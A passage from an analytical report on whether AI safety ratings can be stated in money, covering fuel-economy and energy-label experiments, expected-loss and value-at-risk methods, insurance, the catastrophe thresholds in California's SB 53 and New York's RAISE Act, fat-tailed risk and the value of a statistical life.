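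Even an accurate personal figure may not change what people buy. Allcott and Knittel (2017), in *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, approached customers at seven Ford dealerships and ran a similar experiment online. They calculated what each person would spend on fuel for the cars they were considering, based on how far they drove and how long they expected to keep the car. To make the cost vivid, they compared it with gallons of milk or tickets to Hawaii. Months later, they asked participants what they had bought.

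The 375 buyers from the dealerships and 1,489 from the online experiment chose cars with about the same fuel economy whether or not they had received the information. Allcott and Knittel could rule out, with 90% confidence, that the information had moved more than about 6% of buyers from the less economical to the more economical of their two favourite cars. The online participants had to pass a quiz question on their fuel costs before they could continue, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result. Many buyers may already have known roughly what they would spend on fuel, or cared more about other features of the car. Allcott and Knittel accept that buyers could also have forgotten the figures by the time they bought a car.

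Stressing money can also weaken other motives. *Advertising Energy Saving Programs* (Schwartz, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 1,172 Americans read an advert for a scheme to cut their electricity use. People who read about its environmental benefits rated their willingness to enrol at 6.16 out of 8, compared with 5.74 for those who read about saving money and 5.89 for those who read about both. When the advert mentioned only money, the share of people who gave the environment as a reason fell from 24% to 12%. About four in ten gave money as a reason whichever advert they read.

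The difference is small, and Schwartz and colleagues did not measure whether anybody enrolled. But it suggests that a manager who reads on a hazard label that unsafe advice will cost her agency $12,000 a year may start to treat harm to her clients as a business expense to weigh against the price of the software. Stating both the harm and the cost on the label might not prevent this, since adding the environmental benefit to the money advert did not clearly help, but nobody has tested it.

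In *Meta-analysis on comparative impact of behavioral, information, and monetary interventions*, Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues (2026) find that labels and information have small to medium effects on purchases of energy-efficient appliances. They warn that these effects may be overstated because many of the studies rely on what people say they would buy.

Stating a rating in money is most likely to help when the buyer bears the cost, the cost comes up regularly, and it can be measured. Electricity bills, AI subscriptions and the hours staff spend correcting an assistant's letters all meet these conditions. An unsafe answer about heart tablets meets none of them well, because the client bears most of the harm, years may pass between serious cases, and the harm is hard to measure.

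### Four sums of money

People already describe AI systems with several kinds of money figure, and a buyer who confuses them could draw exactly the wrong conclusion.

| Figure | The question it answers | What a low figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Price per completed task | What will the work cost me? | Good news for the buyer |
| Value of paid work done | How much of the work that people are paid for can it do? | Less to delegate, which a freelancer may welcome |
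| Cost to an attacker | How cheaply could somebody do harm with it? | Bad news, mostly for outsiders |
| Expected loss | What will its failures cost me in an average year? | Good news for the deployer, but its clients may still suffer |

If a deployer can simply repeat a failed attempt, the price per completed task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose one product charges $0.40 to draft a rota and succeeds half the time, while another charges $0.90 and succeeds 90% of the time (all figures are invented). A usable rota costs $0.80 from the first and $1.00 from the second. But somebody has to check every draft, and a manager who left out that cost would choose the more expensive product. If each check takes $6 of a coordinator's time, a usable rota costs $12.80 from the first product and $7.67 from the second.

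The best-known measure of paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

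That is rapid progress for 13 months, but the score counts projects rather than dollars. If an agent completes 40 projects worth $50 each and fails at 60 worth $1,000 each, it scores 40% but has done only about 3% of the work by value. The buyer also has to find out which 40 results are good. Neither figure is much use to a home-care agency, because freelance projects such as designs and videos have little in common with answering a worried daughter's questions.

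Security researchers sometimes report what an attack costs. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on the institute's hardest simulated company network had a median cost of $168. The model's safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. Such a figure indicates how many people could afford to attempt an attack, but not how much damage they would do. A low cost might also help a firm that wants to use the model to test its own defences.

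Only the expected loss estimates the deployer's own risk in money. It is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

### How specialists calculate an expected loss

The usual methods come from computer security. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) splits a risk into how often a loss occurs and how much it costs each time. Huwyler (2025), in *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend*, applies the same idea to AI projects through the annual loss expectancy:

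annual loss expectancy = cost of one incident × incidents per year

Nobody knows either number exactly, so analysts choose a lowest, a most likely and a highest value for each. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the loss for one imaginary year, and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts can then report the average yearly loss, the range of losses, or the "value at risk", which is the loss that a chosen share of years (often 95%) does not exceed.

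Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, builds such a model for AI. In his main example, criminals tamper with the data behind a hiring system so that it favours men. He enters these values:

| Input | Lowest | Most likely | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Strength of the attackers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Strength of the defences | 10% | 20% | 30% |
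| Lost productivity per attack | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of a fine or court judgment | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Cost of the fine or judgment | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

The attackers are so much stronger than the defences that almost every attack succeeds. A common formula estimates the average of each range as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. That gives about 5.2 attacks a year at about $10,800 each, or about $56,000 a year. From 1,000 simulated years, Enríquez reports an AI value at risk of $81,262.

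The precision of that figure is misleading, because he gives no source for any of the inputs. In another of his examples about biased hiring, the most likely loss in the category that includes fines is $1 million instead of $8,000. He also discards the highest and lowest tenths of the simulated years before taking the 95th percentile of the rest. The reported figure is therefore only the 86th percentile of all the years, and about one year in seven was worse than what he calls the worst annual loss. Discarding the highest tenth removes the rare, very expensive years that are the main reason to calculate a value at risk.

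Enríquez has better data on privacy. He collected fines that the French data protection authority imposed between 2018 and 2024, and used an average of €853,731 to judge a tool that hides personal data in a chatbot's answers. The tool costs €100,000 and works for 80% of clients, which gives a return of 582%. But this calculation assumes that a firm without the tool would certainly be fined. If the firm had a 1% chance of such a fine, the tool would save it less than €7,000 on average. The tool would pay for itself only if the chance were at least 15%.

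People who supply the inputs may also have reasons to prefer one answer. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) observe that scores for likelihood and impact depend heavily on subjective judgment, and that teams who want to launch a product are tempted to understate risks. They propose replacing these judgments with 64 factors that an assessor can check, such as whether anyone has tested the system for bias. This would make it harder to overlook a problem. But adding up the factors produces a score rather than a probability, so nobody can multiply it by a sum of money to get an expected loss.

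Sellers of safeguards have the opposite temptation, since a bigger estimated loss makes their product look like better value. Some advocates of these methods also earn money from them. Jack Jones, who created FAIR, co-founded RiskLens, which sold software for the calculations, and Siegel adapted his article from a book he was selling. Enríquez declares no funding and no conflict of interest. A commercial interest doesn't make a method wrong, and splitting a risk into frequency and cost is sensible. But a consultant can always produce a number, even without data, so a buyer should ask where each input came from.

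### What would unsafe answers cost the home-care agency?

The home-care manager can do the simplest version on paper. With 600 hazardous conversations a year, or 1 in 200, she can expect 2.4 violating answers from Assistant A and 10.8 from Assistant B. Suppose each violating answer costs the agency $5,000 on average, in staff time, compensation and lost clients:

- Assistant A: 2.4 × $5,000 = $12,000 a year
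- Assistant B: 10.8 × $5,000 = $54,000 a year

Both the 1 in 200 and the $5,000 are guesses. If she has never counted her hazardous conversations, the true share might be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50.

| Hazardous conversations | Number a year | Assistant A | Assistant B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 60 | $1,200 | $5,400 | $4,200 |
| 1 in 200 | 600 | $12,000 | $54,000 | $42,000 |
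| 1 in 50 | 2,400 | $48,000 | $216,000 | $168,000 |

The agency has the same clients whichever assistant it buys, so the uncertainty about exposure affects both cost figures equally, and B always costs 4.5 times as much as A. A label that printed "$1,200 to $48,000" for A and "$5,400 to $216,000" for B would make them look hard to tell apart, because the ranges overlap. The manager can be confident that A is safer even if she knows very little about what either will cost her. This assumes that a violating answer costs the same from both assistants and that her clients' questions resemble the test prompts. If A's violations were mostly about medicines, the comparison could reverse.

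She needs the dollar figures only if A costs more than B. Each hazardous conversation costs $20 on average with A (0.4% of $5,000) and $90 with B, a difference of $70. If A's subscription costs $20,000 a year more, it pays for itself at about 286 hazardous conversations a year, or 24 a month. A rough count is enough to compare with that threshold. If she searches last month's messages for medicines, falls and chest pain and finds 50 hazardous conversations, A is worth the money. If she finds three, the extra cost would have to be justified by the harm to clients rather than the cost to the agency.

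Comparing these figures with the agency's current losses may matter more than either figure alone. Huwyler recommends subtracting the expected loss with AI from the expected loss without it. If the coordinators who now answer the phone give unsafe answers to 1% of the same 600 questions, their mistakes cost $30,000 a year. A would reduce that loss by $18,000, and B would increase it by $24,000. If a vendor showed only A's $12,000, a safety improvement would look like a new cost.

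An average of $5,000 also doesn't show how the losses are spread. A wrong answer from a chatbot can be cheap. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. A wrong answer about heart tablets may do no harm, or it may kill someone. Suppose 99 out of 100 violating answers cost the agency nothing and the other costs $500,000. The average is still $5,000, but in any one year the agency has about a 2% chance of a ruinous loss with A and about a 10% chance with B. A manager who budgeted $12,000 a year would lose either nothing or at least $500,000.

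### What belongs on the label

An issuer doesn't know an agency's exposure or what a failure will cost there, so the label should state the rate and let the deployer convert it into money. The EU energy label does this by listing kilowatt-hours, which shoppers can multiply by their own electricity price. Newell and Siikamäki found that people can make this conversion well. Homeowners whose labels showed only physical energy use valued a kilowatt-hour at 11.8 cents, when the average price was 11.5 cents. But they had been paying electricity bills for years, and care managers don't get regular bills that would teach them what unsafe answers cost.

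She would need some help, which a calculator linked from the label could give:

| The label states | The deployer supplies |
|---|---|
| Unsafe answers per 1,000 hazardous questions, with the range | Conversations per year |
| What counts as a hazardous question, with examples | The share that are hazardous |
| The version and safeguards tested | How many unsafe answers staff would catch in time |
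| The price per completed task on a standard set of tasks | The cost of checking, and of an unsafe answer that gets through |

If a buyer doesn't know her own figures, the calculator could offer typical ones for her sector, as Davis and Metcalf's labels did with state averages. An average for home-care agencies would be far more useful than one for all businesses. Someone would have to collect it first, and care associations could do this by asking a few dozen agencies to count their hazardous conversations for a month.

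The result should appear as a range, with the number of unsafe answers before the cost. A manager who reads "between 1 and 43 unsafe answers a year" will be reminded that each one goes to a client. If she also wants the cost to her agency, she can enter her own figure, knowing that it is a guess.

### What an insurance premium reveals

An insurer covering an agency's AI losses will lose money if it underestimates them, so it has a better reason to be accurate than a vendor or a consultant does. A simple premium is the claims the insurer expects to pay, divided by the share of its premiums it spends on claims. If that share is 60%, expected claims of $12,000 from Assistant A would mean a premium of $20,000, and B's $54,000 would mean $90,000. Quotes for both assistants, for the same agency and on the same terms, would give a buyer one of the clearest safety ratings available.

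Insurers seldom publish what they charge for AI risks, so in 2026 a buyer can't look up a market price for one model and compare it with another's. Many businesses have liability policies that never mention AI, and may find out only after a claim whether they are covered. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. But since 2018 Munich Re has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI errors. Huwyler writes that some insurers may charge more to organisations that rely heavily on AI, but he gives no figures.

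Even a quote for the agency itself can be hard to interpret. An insurer pays only for harm that leads to a claim, so if only one in ten harmed clients makes a claim, the premium may be misleadingly low. The premium also depends on the excess, the part of each claim that the customer pays. If every violating answer cost $5,000 and the excess were $10,000, the insurer would never pay, and the premium would not reflect the $12,000 the agency loses each year. If instead one violating answer in 100 cost $500,000, the same excess would barely lower the premium.

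An insurer also needs past claims to set a price, and few exist for AI models that are only months old. An insurer that can't tell whether A or B is safer will charge the same to cover either. Agencies that chose carefully may then find the price too high and stop buying insurance, as owners of good cars stop selling in Akerlof's used-car market. A trustworthy hazard rating could help, since an insurer might use it to charge less for covering the safer product, even if the manager never read the rating.

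An exclusion is harder to interpret than a premium. The insurer may think AI is dangerous, may simply have no data, or may worry about many customers claiming at once. If 5,000 agencies run the same model and an update makes its advice worse, all of them may have claims in the same week, whereas a warehouse fire in Leeds doesn't make one in Bristol more likely. An insurer may refuse that risk even when the expected loss for each agency is small.

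Before she signs a contract, the manager could still ask her insurer in writing whether her policy covers wrong advice from an AI system, what the excess is, and whether the premium would change if she chose B instead of A or had a nurse check every answer about medicines. If the insurer would lower the premium for the nurse's checks but not for the safer assistant, it probably trusts the checks more than the vendor's test results.

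## Can catastrophic risk be stated in money?

Even an accurate insurance premium for the home-care agency would leave out the chance that somebody uses the same model to release a disease or shut down a power grid. Most of the victims would be strangers to the agency. Lawmakers and AI developers already define catastrophes partly in dollars, which can give the impression that somebody has calculated what these risks cost.

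### Dollar thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy behind the High and Critical tiers, addresses "severe harm", defined partly as "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a far lower threshold for "catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts the same definition as SB 53.

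| Document | Harm to people | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property in one incident |

A harm qualifies if it passes either threshold. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Congress could still override both laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that it had not done so by late November.

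OpenAI also uses the lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion and notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. A buyer who reads that a model poses no "catastrophic" risk therefore needs to know which document's definition the developer is using. The higher threshold may also change, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

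Both state laws also count harm only if it comes about in one of three ways. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If a popular assistant gave bad advice about heart tablets and 60 people died over a year, the deaths would probably not count, because they were separate incidents and the assistant did none of those things.

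These figures define which incidents count as catastrophic, but they do not put a monetary value on the harm. An incident that injures 51 people and one that kills a million are both catastrophic, and neither law puts a probability on them. Reading the thresholds as prices gives absurd results. An earlier version of the RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That would value a life at $10 million. The final version halved the number of people and kept the dollar figure, which would raise the value to $20 million. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the value would be $100 million. New York's legislators changed the number of people to bring their definition into line with California's, not because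 they had reassessed the value of a life.

### Strangers bear the loss

To price a catastrophe, one could try the method for ordinary losses and multiply the cost by the probability. Suppose that by using an AI assistant the agency adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion, perhaps because criminals could hijack the assistant and use it to attack other computers. The agency owns $2 million in assets and can't lose more than that. With *p* for the probability, *D* for the damage and *A* for the agency's assets:

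- expected loss to society: *p* × *D* = $1 million a year
- expected loss to the agency: *p* × *A* = $2 a year

The manager could calculate her own loss correctly and still leave out 99.9998% of the harm. Lawyers and economists call such a firm "judgment-proof" because a court can't collect money the firm doesn't have. A larger company has more to lose, but even a developer with $100 billion would count only a tenth of the damage.

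If a label showed the agency's own expected loss, catastrophic risk would look trivial. Showing the expected loss to society would avoid this, but the manager would have no financial reason to act on that figure.

### Nobody knows the probability

The one in a million is invented, and the answer depends entirely on it:

| Chance of disaster each year | Expected loss to society | Expected loss to the agency |
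|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $200 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $2 |
| 1 in 100 million | $10,000 | 2 cents |

In the last row, the expected damage from a catastrophe is slightly less than the $12,000 that Assistant A's unsafe answers might cost the agency. In the first row, it is more than 8,000 times as much. A deployer therefore can't tell whether catastrophe or unsafe answers are the bigger problem.

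Experience won't soon show how likely a disaster is. If none happens in *n* years of use, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible yearly probability at about 3/*n*. Showing that the yearly probability is below one in a million would therefore take three million deployment-years without a disaster, and showing one in 100 million would take 300 million. Even that assumes that deployments fail independently, which is doubtful when thousands run the same model.

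Adding up the risk across many deployments at least rules out some guesses. If a million organisations each added an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster per year, the chance of a disaster within a year would be about 63%. One in a million is therefore probably too high an estimate for an ordinary care agency. At one in 100 million each, the total would be about 1% a year, which no government should ignore, although each agency's share looks negligible.

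The manager could compare the cost of unsafe advice from Assistants A and B without knowing her own exposure, but she can't compare their catastrophic risk that way. She would need to know how much more likely a disaster is with one than with the other, and no test measures that. Testers can find out whether a model answers questions about nerve agents, but the chance that somebody then makes and releases one depends on criminals, laboratories and the police.

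### Fat tails

Even somebody with a good estimate of the average disaster might get the expected loss badly wrong, because the rarest and largest disasters can account for most of it. Suppose a $1 billion disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and each disaster ten times as large is ten times less likely:

- $1 billion × 1/1,000 = $1 million
- $10 billion × 1/10,000 = $1 million
- $100 billion × 1/100,000 = $1 million

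If a disaster ten times as large is a tenth as likely, each tenfold step in size adds another $1 million to the expected loss, so the total depends on where one stops counting. A distribution like this has a "fat tail". If each disaster ten times as large were instead 100 times less likely, the steps would add $1 million, $100,000, $10,000 and so on, and the total would never exceed about $1.11 million.

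Damage in dollars has to stop somewhere, because the world has only so much wealth. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the sum can become infinite anyway, since money is worth more to people who have almost none. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra dollar for people in the future. In a simple form:

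value of a guaranteed future dollar = *β* × E[*C*⁻ᵃ]

Here *C* is future consumption as a multiple of today's, *β* is a discount for having to wait, *a* measures how much people dislike risk, and E means the average over possible futures, weighted by probability. With *a* = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone with a hundredth of today's. If the probability of futures with very low consumption doesn't fall fast enough to offset the rising value of a dollar, the average is infinite.

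Weitzman argued that this is likely when there are few observations, because people have to use the same scant data to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and their uncertainty about that makes the tail fatter. He wrote about the climate, for which scientists have long temperature records, but nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would give up almost everything to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of ruin, but people accept small risks of death whenever they cross a road. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change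 Policy* (2011) that with a reasonable limit on the value of an extra dollar, a fat tail does not necessarily justify spending more than a thin one. The infinity also disappears if people have secure savings, because their consumption then can't fall to zero.

These objections are convincing reasons to reject an infinite price, but they don't show which finite price to use. Weitzman himself avoided an infinite result by setting a cap that reflects how much people value the survival of civilisation, and he showed that the result grows without limit as the cap rises. If an issuer printed an expected catastrophic loss on a label, the figure would depend mostly on the cap the issuer chose.

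### The value of a life

Much of the harm in a catastrophe would be deaths, and governments have a way to express those in money. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a safety measure that lowers their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the measure would prevent one death on average. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. American agencies use roughly this figure to decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth building. It describes what people pay for small reductions in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

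Valuing a risk by what people would pay to remove it works best when the risk is small for each person and spread across a population that otherwise carries on as before. For larger risks, the calculated value no longer matches what people would pay. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. Removing a 50% chance would be worth $5 million, which hardly anyone has.

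The method works even less well for the end of a society. Multiplying $10 million by 8.2 billion people gives $82 quadrillion, or roughly 700 years of the world's output. Nobody could pay that sum, and it applies an American valuation to people with a fraction of American incomes. It also leaves out everything that exists only while a society does, such as its language, its courts and the children people expected to have. After a bad road accident, the survivors bury the dead, compensate the families and redesign the junction, but nobody could do the equivalent after the worst AI disasters.

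The method is still usable at the lower end of the legal definitions. Fifty deaths are valued at $500 million, and the $1 trillion disaster in the home-care example could represent 100,000 deaths.

### Several catastrophes at once

An issuer that prices biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks separately and adds up the results can get the wrong answer, even when every probability and cost is known. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck explain why in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). Paying to avert one catastrophe leaves a society with less money and also makes its future less bleak, so the value of averting the next one changes.

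As an invented example, suppose a society would permanently give up 20% of its consumption to avert either of two equal catastrophes, and averting each would cost 18%. Each project passes a cost–benefit test by itself. But under Martin and Pindyck's formula, with a common value for dislike of risk, the society would give up only 33.3% to avert both, less than the 40% the two would add up to. After it has averted one, averting the other is worth 16.7% of its remaining consumption, which is less than the 18% it costs, so the best choice is to avert only one.

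The price of one hazard depends on other hazards only when the catastrophes are large enough to change how rich a whole society is. A $1 billion incident is too small to do that, so pricing it separately would do little harm. For the largest risks, the price of an AI hazard would depend partly on what the country was doing about pandemics and nuclear war, which a software tester can't be expected to know.

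### The case for pricing

Some economists accept much of this and calculate a figure anyway, because governments have to decide how much to spend on prevention. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the danger like the mortality risk in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of its output to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. His rough calculation multiplies three numbers:

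*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

On the left, *s* is the share of GDP to spend. Jones assumes that spending 1% more reduces the risk by 0.01% of its level (an effectiveness of 0.01), that the risk of extinction is 1%, and that a life is worth 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The result is about 1.8% of GDP.

In the full model he assumes that the 1% risk arises once, after ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. He gets this result without giving any weight to future generations.

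If the risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend falls to 8.3% of GDP. In the same equation, it reaches zero at a risk of about 0.24%, because the first dollar no longer buys enough safety. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, the best amount averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP but was zero in about a third of them, as Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school.

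Forecasters disagree so widely that the recommended spending depends on whose estimate is used. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. If these risks are spread evenly over the decades, Jones's model recommends spending about 5% of GDP under the experts' estimate and nothing under the superforecasters'. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released and may well think differently now. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites found medians of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

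Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to make advanced AI safe, even if the risk is about 1%. They assume that the money would buy complete safety, which is much more generous than Jones's assumption and makes paying look more attractive.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue, more practically, that the American government's usual cost–benefit rules already justify spending much more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Their proposed programme would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgment, reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For about 330 million Americans, a reduction of 0.1 points means 330,000 fewer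 expected deaths, worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million each. Even if the programme reduced the risk by only an eighth as much, the benefit to Americans alive today would exceed the cost.

The value of a statistical life suits this case better than extinction as a whole, because a change of 0.1 percentage points is small for each person. But the calculation treats a 1-in-1,000 chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain deaths of one person in 1,000. Many people would consider the first much worse, since nobody would be left to recover. If they are right, the $3.3 trillion estimate is too low.

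The least well supported number in each of these calculations is how much the spending would reduce the risk. Nobody has measured it, and Jones's simulations draw it at random from nearly the whole possible range. His work supports the claim that large spending can make sense even if a government thinks disaster is unlikely and doesn't care about the distant future, but it doesn't support a particular figure such as 15.8%.

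### Making somebody pay

Liability law could make a company pay for part of the loss it causes to strangers. But courts normally act after the harm, and after the worst disasters there may be no company left to sue or no court to hear the case. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a developer's model creates an expected catastrophic loss of $1 million a year and has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a smaller warning accident. The developer would have to pay an extra $100 million after each warning accident for its expected payments to equal the expected loss. That would bankrupt many firms, so Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

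His proposal gives companies a reason to act before a catastrophe, which ordinary liability mostly fails to do. However, the court would still need to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that has not happened, and the developer's experts would dispute both estimates. The proposal also does nothing about disasters that come without a warning accident.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for an accident to the maximum insurance available to it, now roughly $16 billion. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that a liability cap does not limit the harm an accident can do. They would still offer AI developers a similar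 cap in return for certified safety practices, because it could persuade companies to document their work properly.

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) also draws on the nuclear model. Trout would make developers liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, whether or not they were careless, and require them to insure against that liability. He is affiliated with the AI Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in AI insurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Weil and Trout, more modestly recommends that governments rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from policies, and that they require leading AI companies bidding for public contracts to have explicit cover for AI risks.

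The premium on a compulsory policy would reflect only the losses the policy covers, so it would not be a market price for the whole catastrophe. If the policy covers $1 billion and a $1 trillion disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the insurer can expect to pay $1,000 a year, a thousandth of the $1 million society can expect to lose. Insurance may do more good through the insurer's inspections and conditions than through its price.

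The state laws do not make companies pay for catastrophes. Under New York's RAISE Act, if a large developer fails to publish the required documents, report an incident or follow its own safety plan, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives victims no new right to sue.

### Governments and deployers need different figures

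The calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley are addressed to governments, which can use a rough figure because they have many ways to respond. They can pay for research, require safeguards or tax developers. They also represent most of the people who would be harmed, so the loss to society is roughly their own loss. If the best estimate of useful spending is between 1% and 20% of GDP and the country spends almost nothing, the government knows it should spend more, even without an exact number.

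The manager can't use such a figure. If somebody told her that her assistant cost society an expected $1 million a year, she could cancel the contract or ignore the message. Cancelling might not prevent much, because the model would still exist and a terrorist could open an account elsewhere. The developer makes most of the decisions that affect the chance of a biological attack, such as whether to release the model and how closely to monitor its users. The agency mainly controls who can log in, which computers the assistant can reach, and whether it can act without approval.

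A government could act on the figure on her behalf by charging the developer a fee for each customer. She would then see a higher subscription price for the riskier assistant and wouldn't need to understand why. But the government would need separate estimates for A and B, and a badly estimated fee could push buyers towards the more dangerous product. A flat tax on computer chips, which Jones suggests to fund safety research, avoids the need to compare the two products but doesn't reward a developer for making its own model safer.

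### How people react to priced lives

Putting catastrophic risk in money can be useful inside a ministry but do harm in public. Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied "taboo trade-offs", in which a person weighs something sacred, such as a life, against money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), people read about a hospital director who had to choose between saving a five-year-old boy and spending the money on other hospital needs. They condemned him if he chose the other needs, but they also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so immediately. When he had to choose between two children, they respected him more for taking his time.

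In an analysis of air pollution, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults. Critics called this the "senior death discount", and the EPA dropped it in 2003 after a public outcry. A home-care agency, whose clients are mostly old, would be unwise to put a price on their lives in its purchasing records.

Juries may punish a company for stating a catastrophic risk in money. For *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service hypothetical cases about car makers whose cars had a dangerous defect. They tended to award higher punitive damages when the company had weighed the cost of a repair against the value of the lives it would save. A company that valued lives more highly, and so gave safety more weight, could even face a larger award, probably because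 jurors took the higher figure as a starting point. These people read short summaries and didn't deliberate like a real jury, but a company lawyer who knows the result has good reason to advise against doing the analysis.

Stating only the number of deaths, with no money figure, is also a problem because readers may not register how much worse a larger number is. Paul Slovic has written for decades about how little people's concern grows as the number of victims rises. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people about sending clean water to refugee camps. People were more willing to help when the water would save 4,500 lives in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. A care manager may feel much the same about "50 deaths" and "thousands of deaths", although the second is at least 40 times worse.

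None of these experiments concerned AI ratings, but the reactions to money and to large numbers are general enough that they probably carry over.

### Alternatives to a price

A rating can describe catastrophic risk without putting a price on it. The table shows four ways to do so, with invented wording.

| Form | What the manager might read | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Testers could not rule out that this model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Safeguards required." | Reject products without the safeguards |
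| Probability range with its source | "Forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 2% to 12%." | Very little |
| Scenario | "A thief uses a carer's password to make the assistant attack other organisations." | Check passwords and practise shutting the assistant down |
| Condition of use | "Do not let the assistant run programs or send bulk messages without a person's approval." | Follow it and write it into the contract |

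A threshold is the easiest to put into a purchasing rule, and developers already work this way. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the rating triggered stronger safeguards without requiring anyone to estimate the cost of an attack. But a threshold doesn't show how far past it a model is, and the manager can't use it to choose between leading models if they have all crossed it. In that case, it is more useful for her to know whether the product has the safeguards that the developer's policy requires.

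The probability range is the most honest way to state how likely a catastrophe is, as long as readers are told who made the estimate, when, and what they were estimating. The 2% and 12% in the table are roughly the median estimates that superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave in the 2022 tournament for a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. They cover the risk from AI as a whole and are the same for Assistants A and B, so they belong in a report to a government rather than on a product label. The range would also be useful to buyers if testers could estimate how much a particular model adds to the risk.

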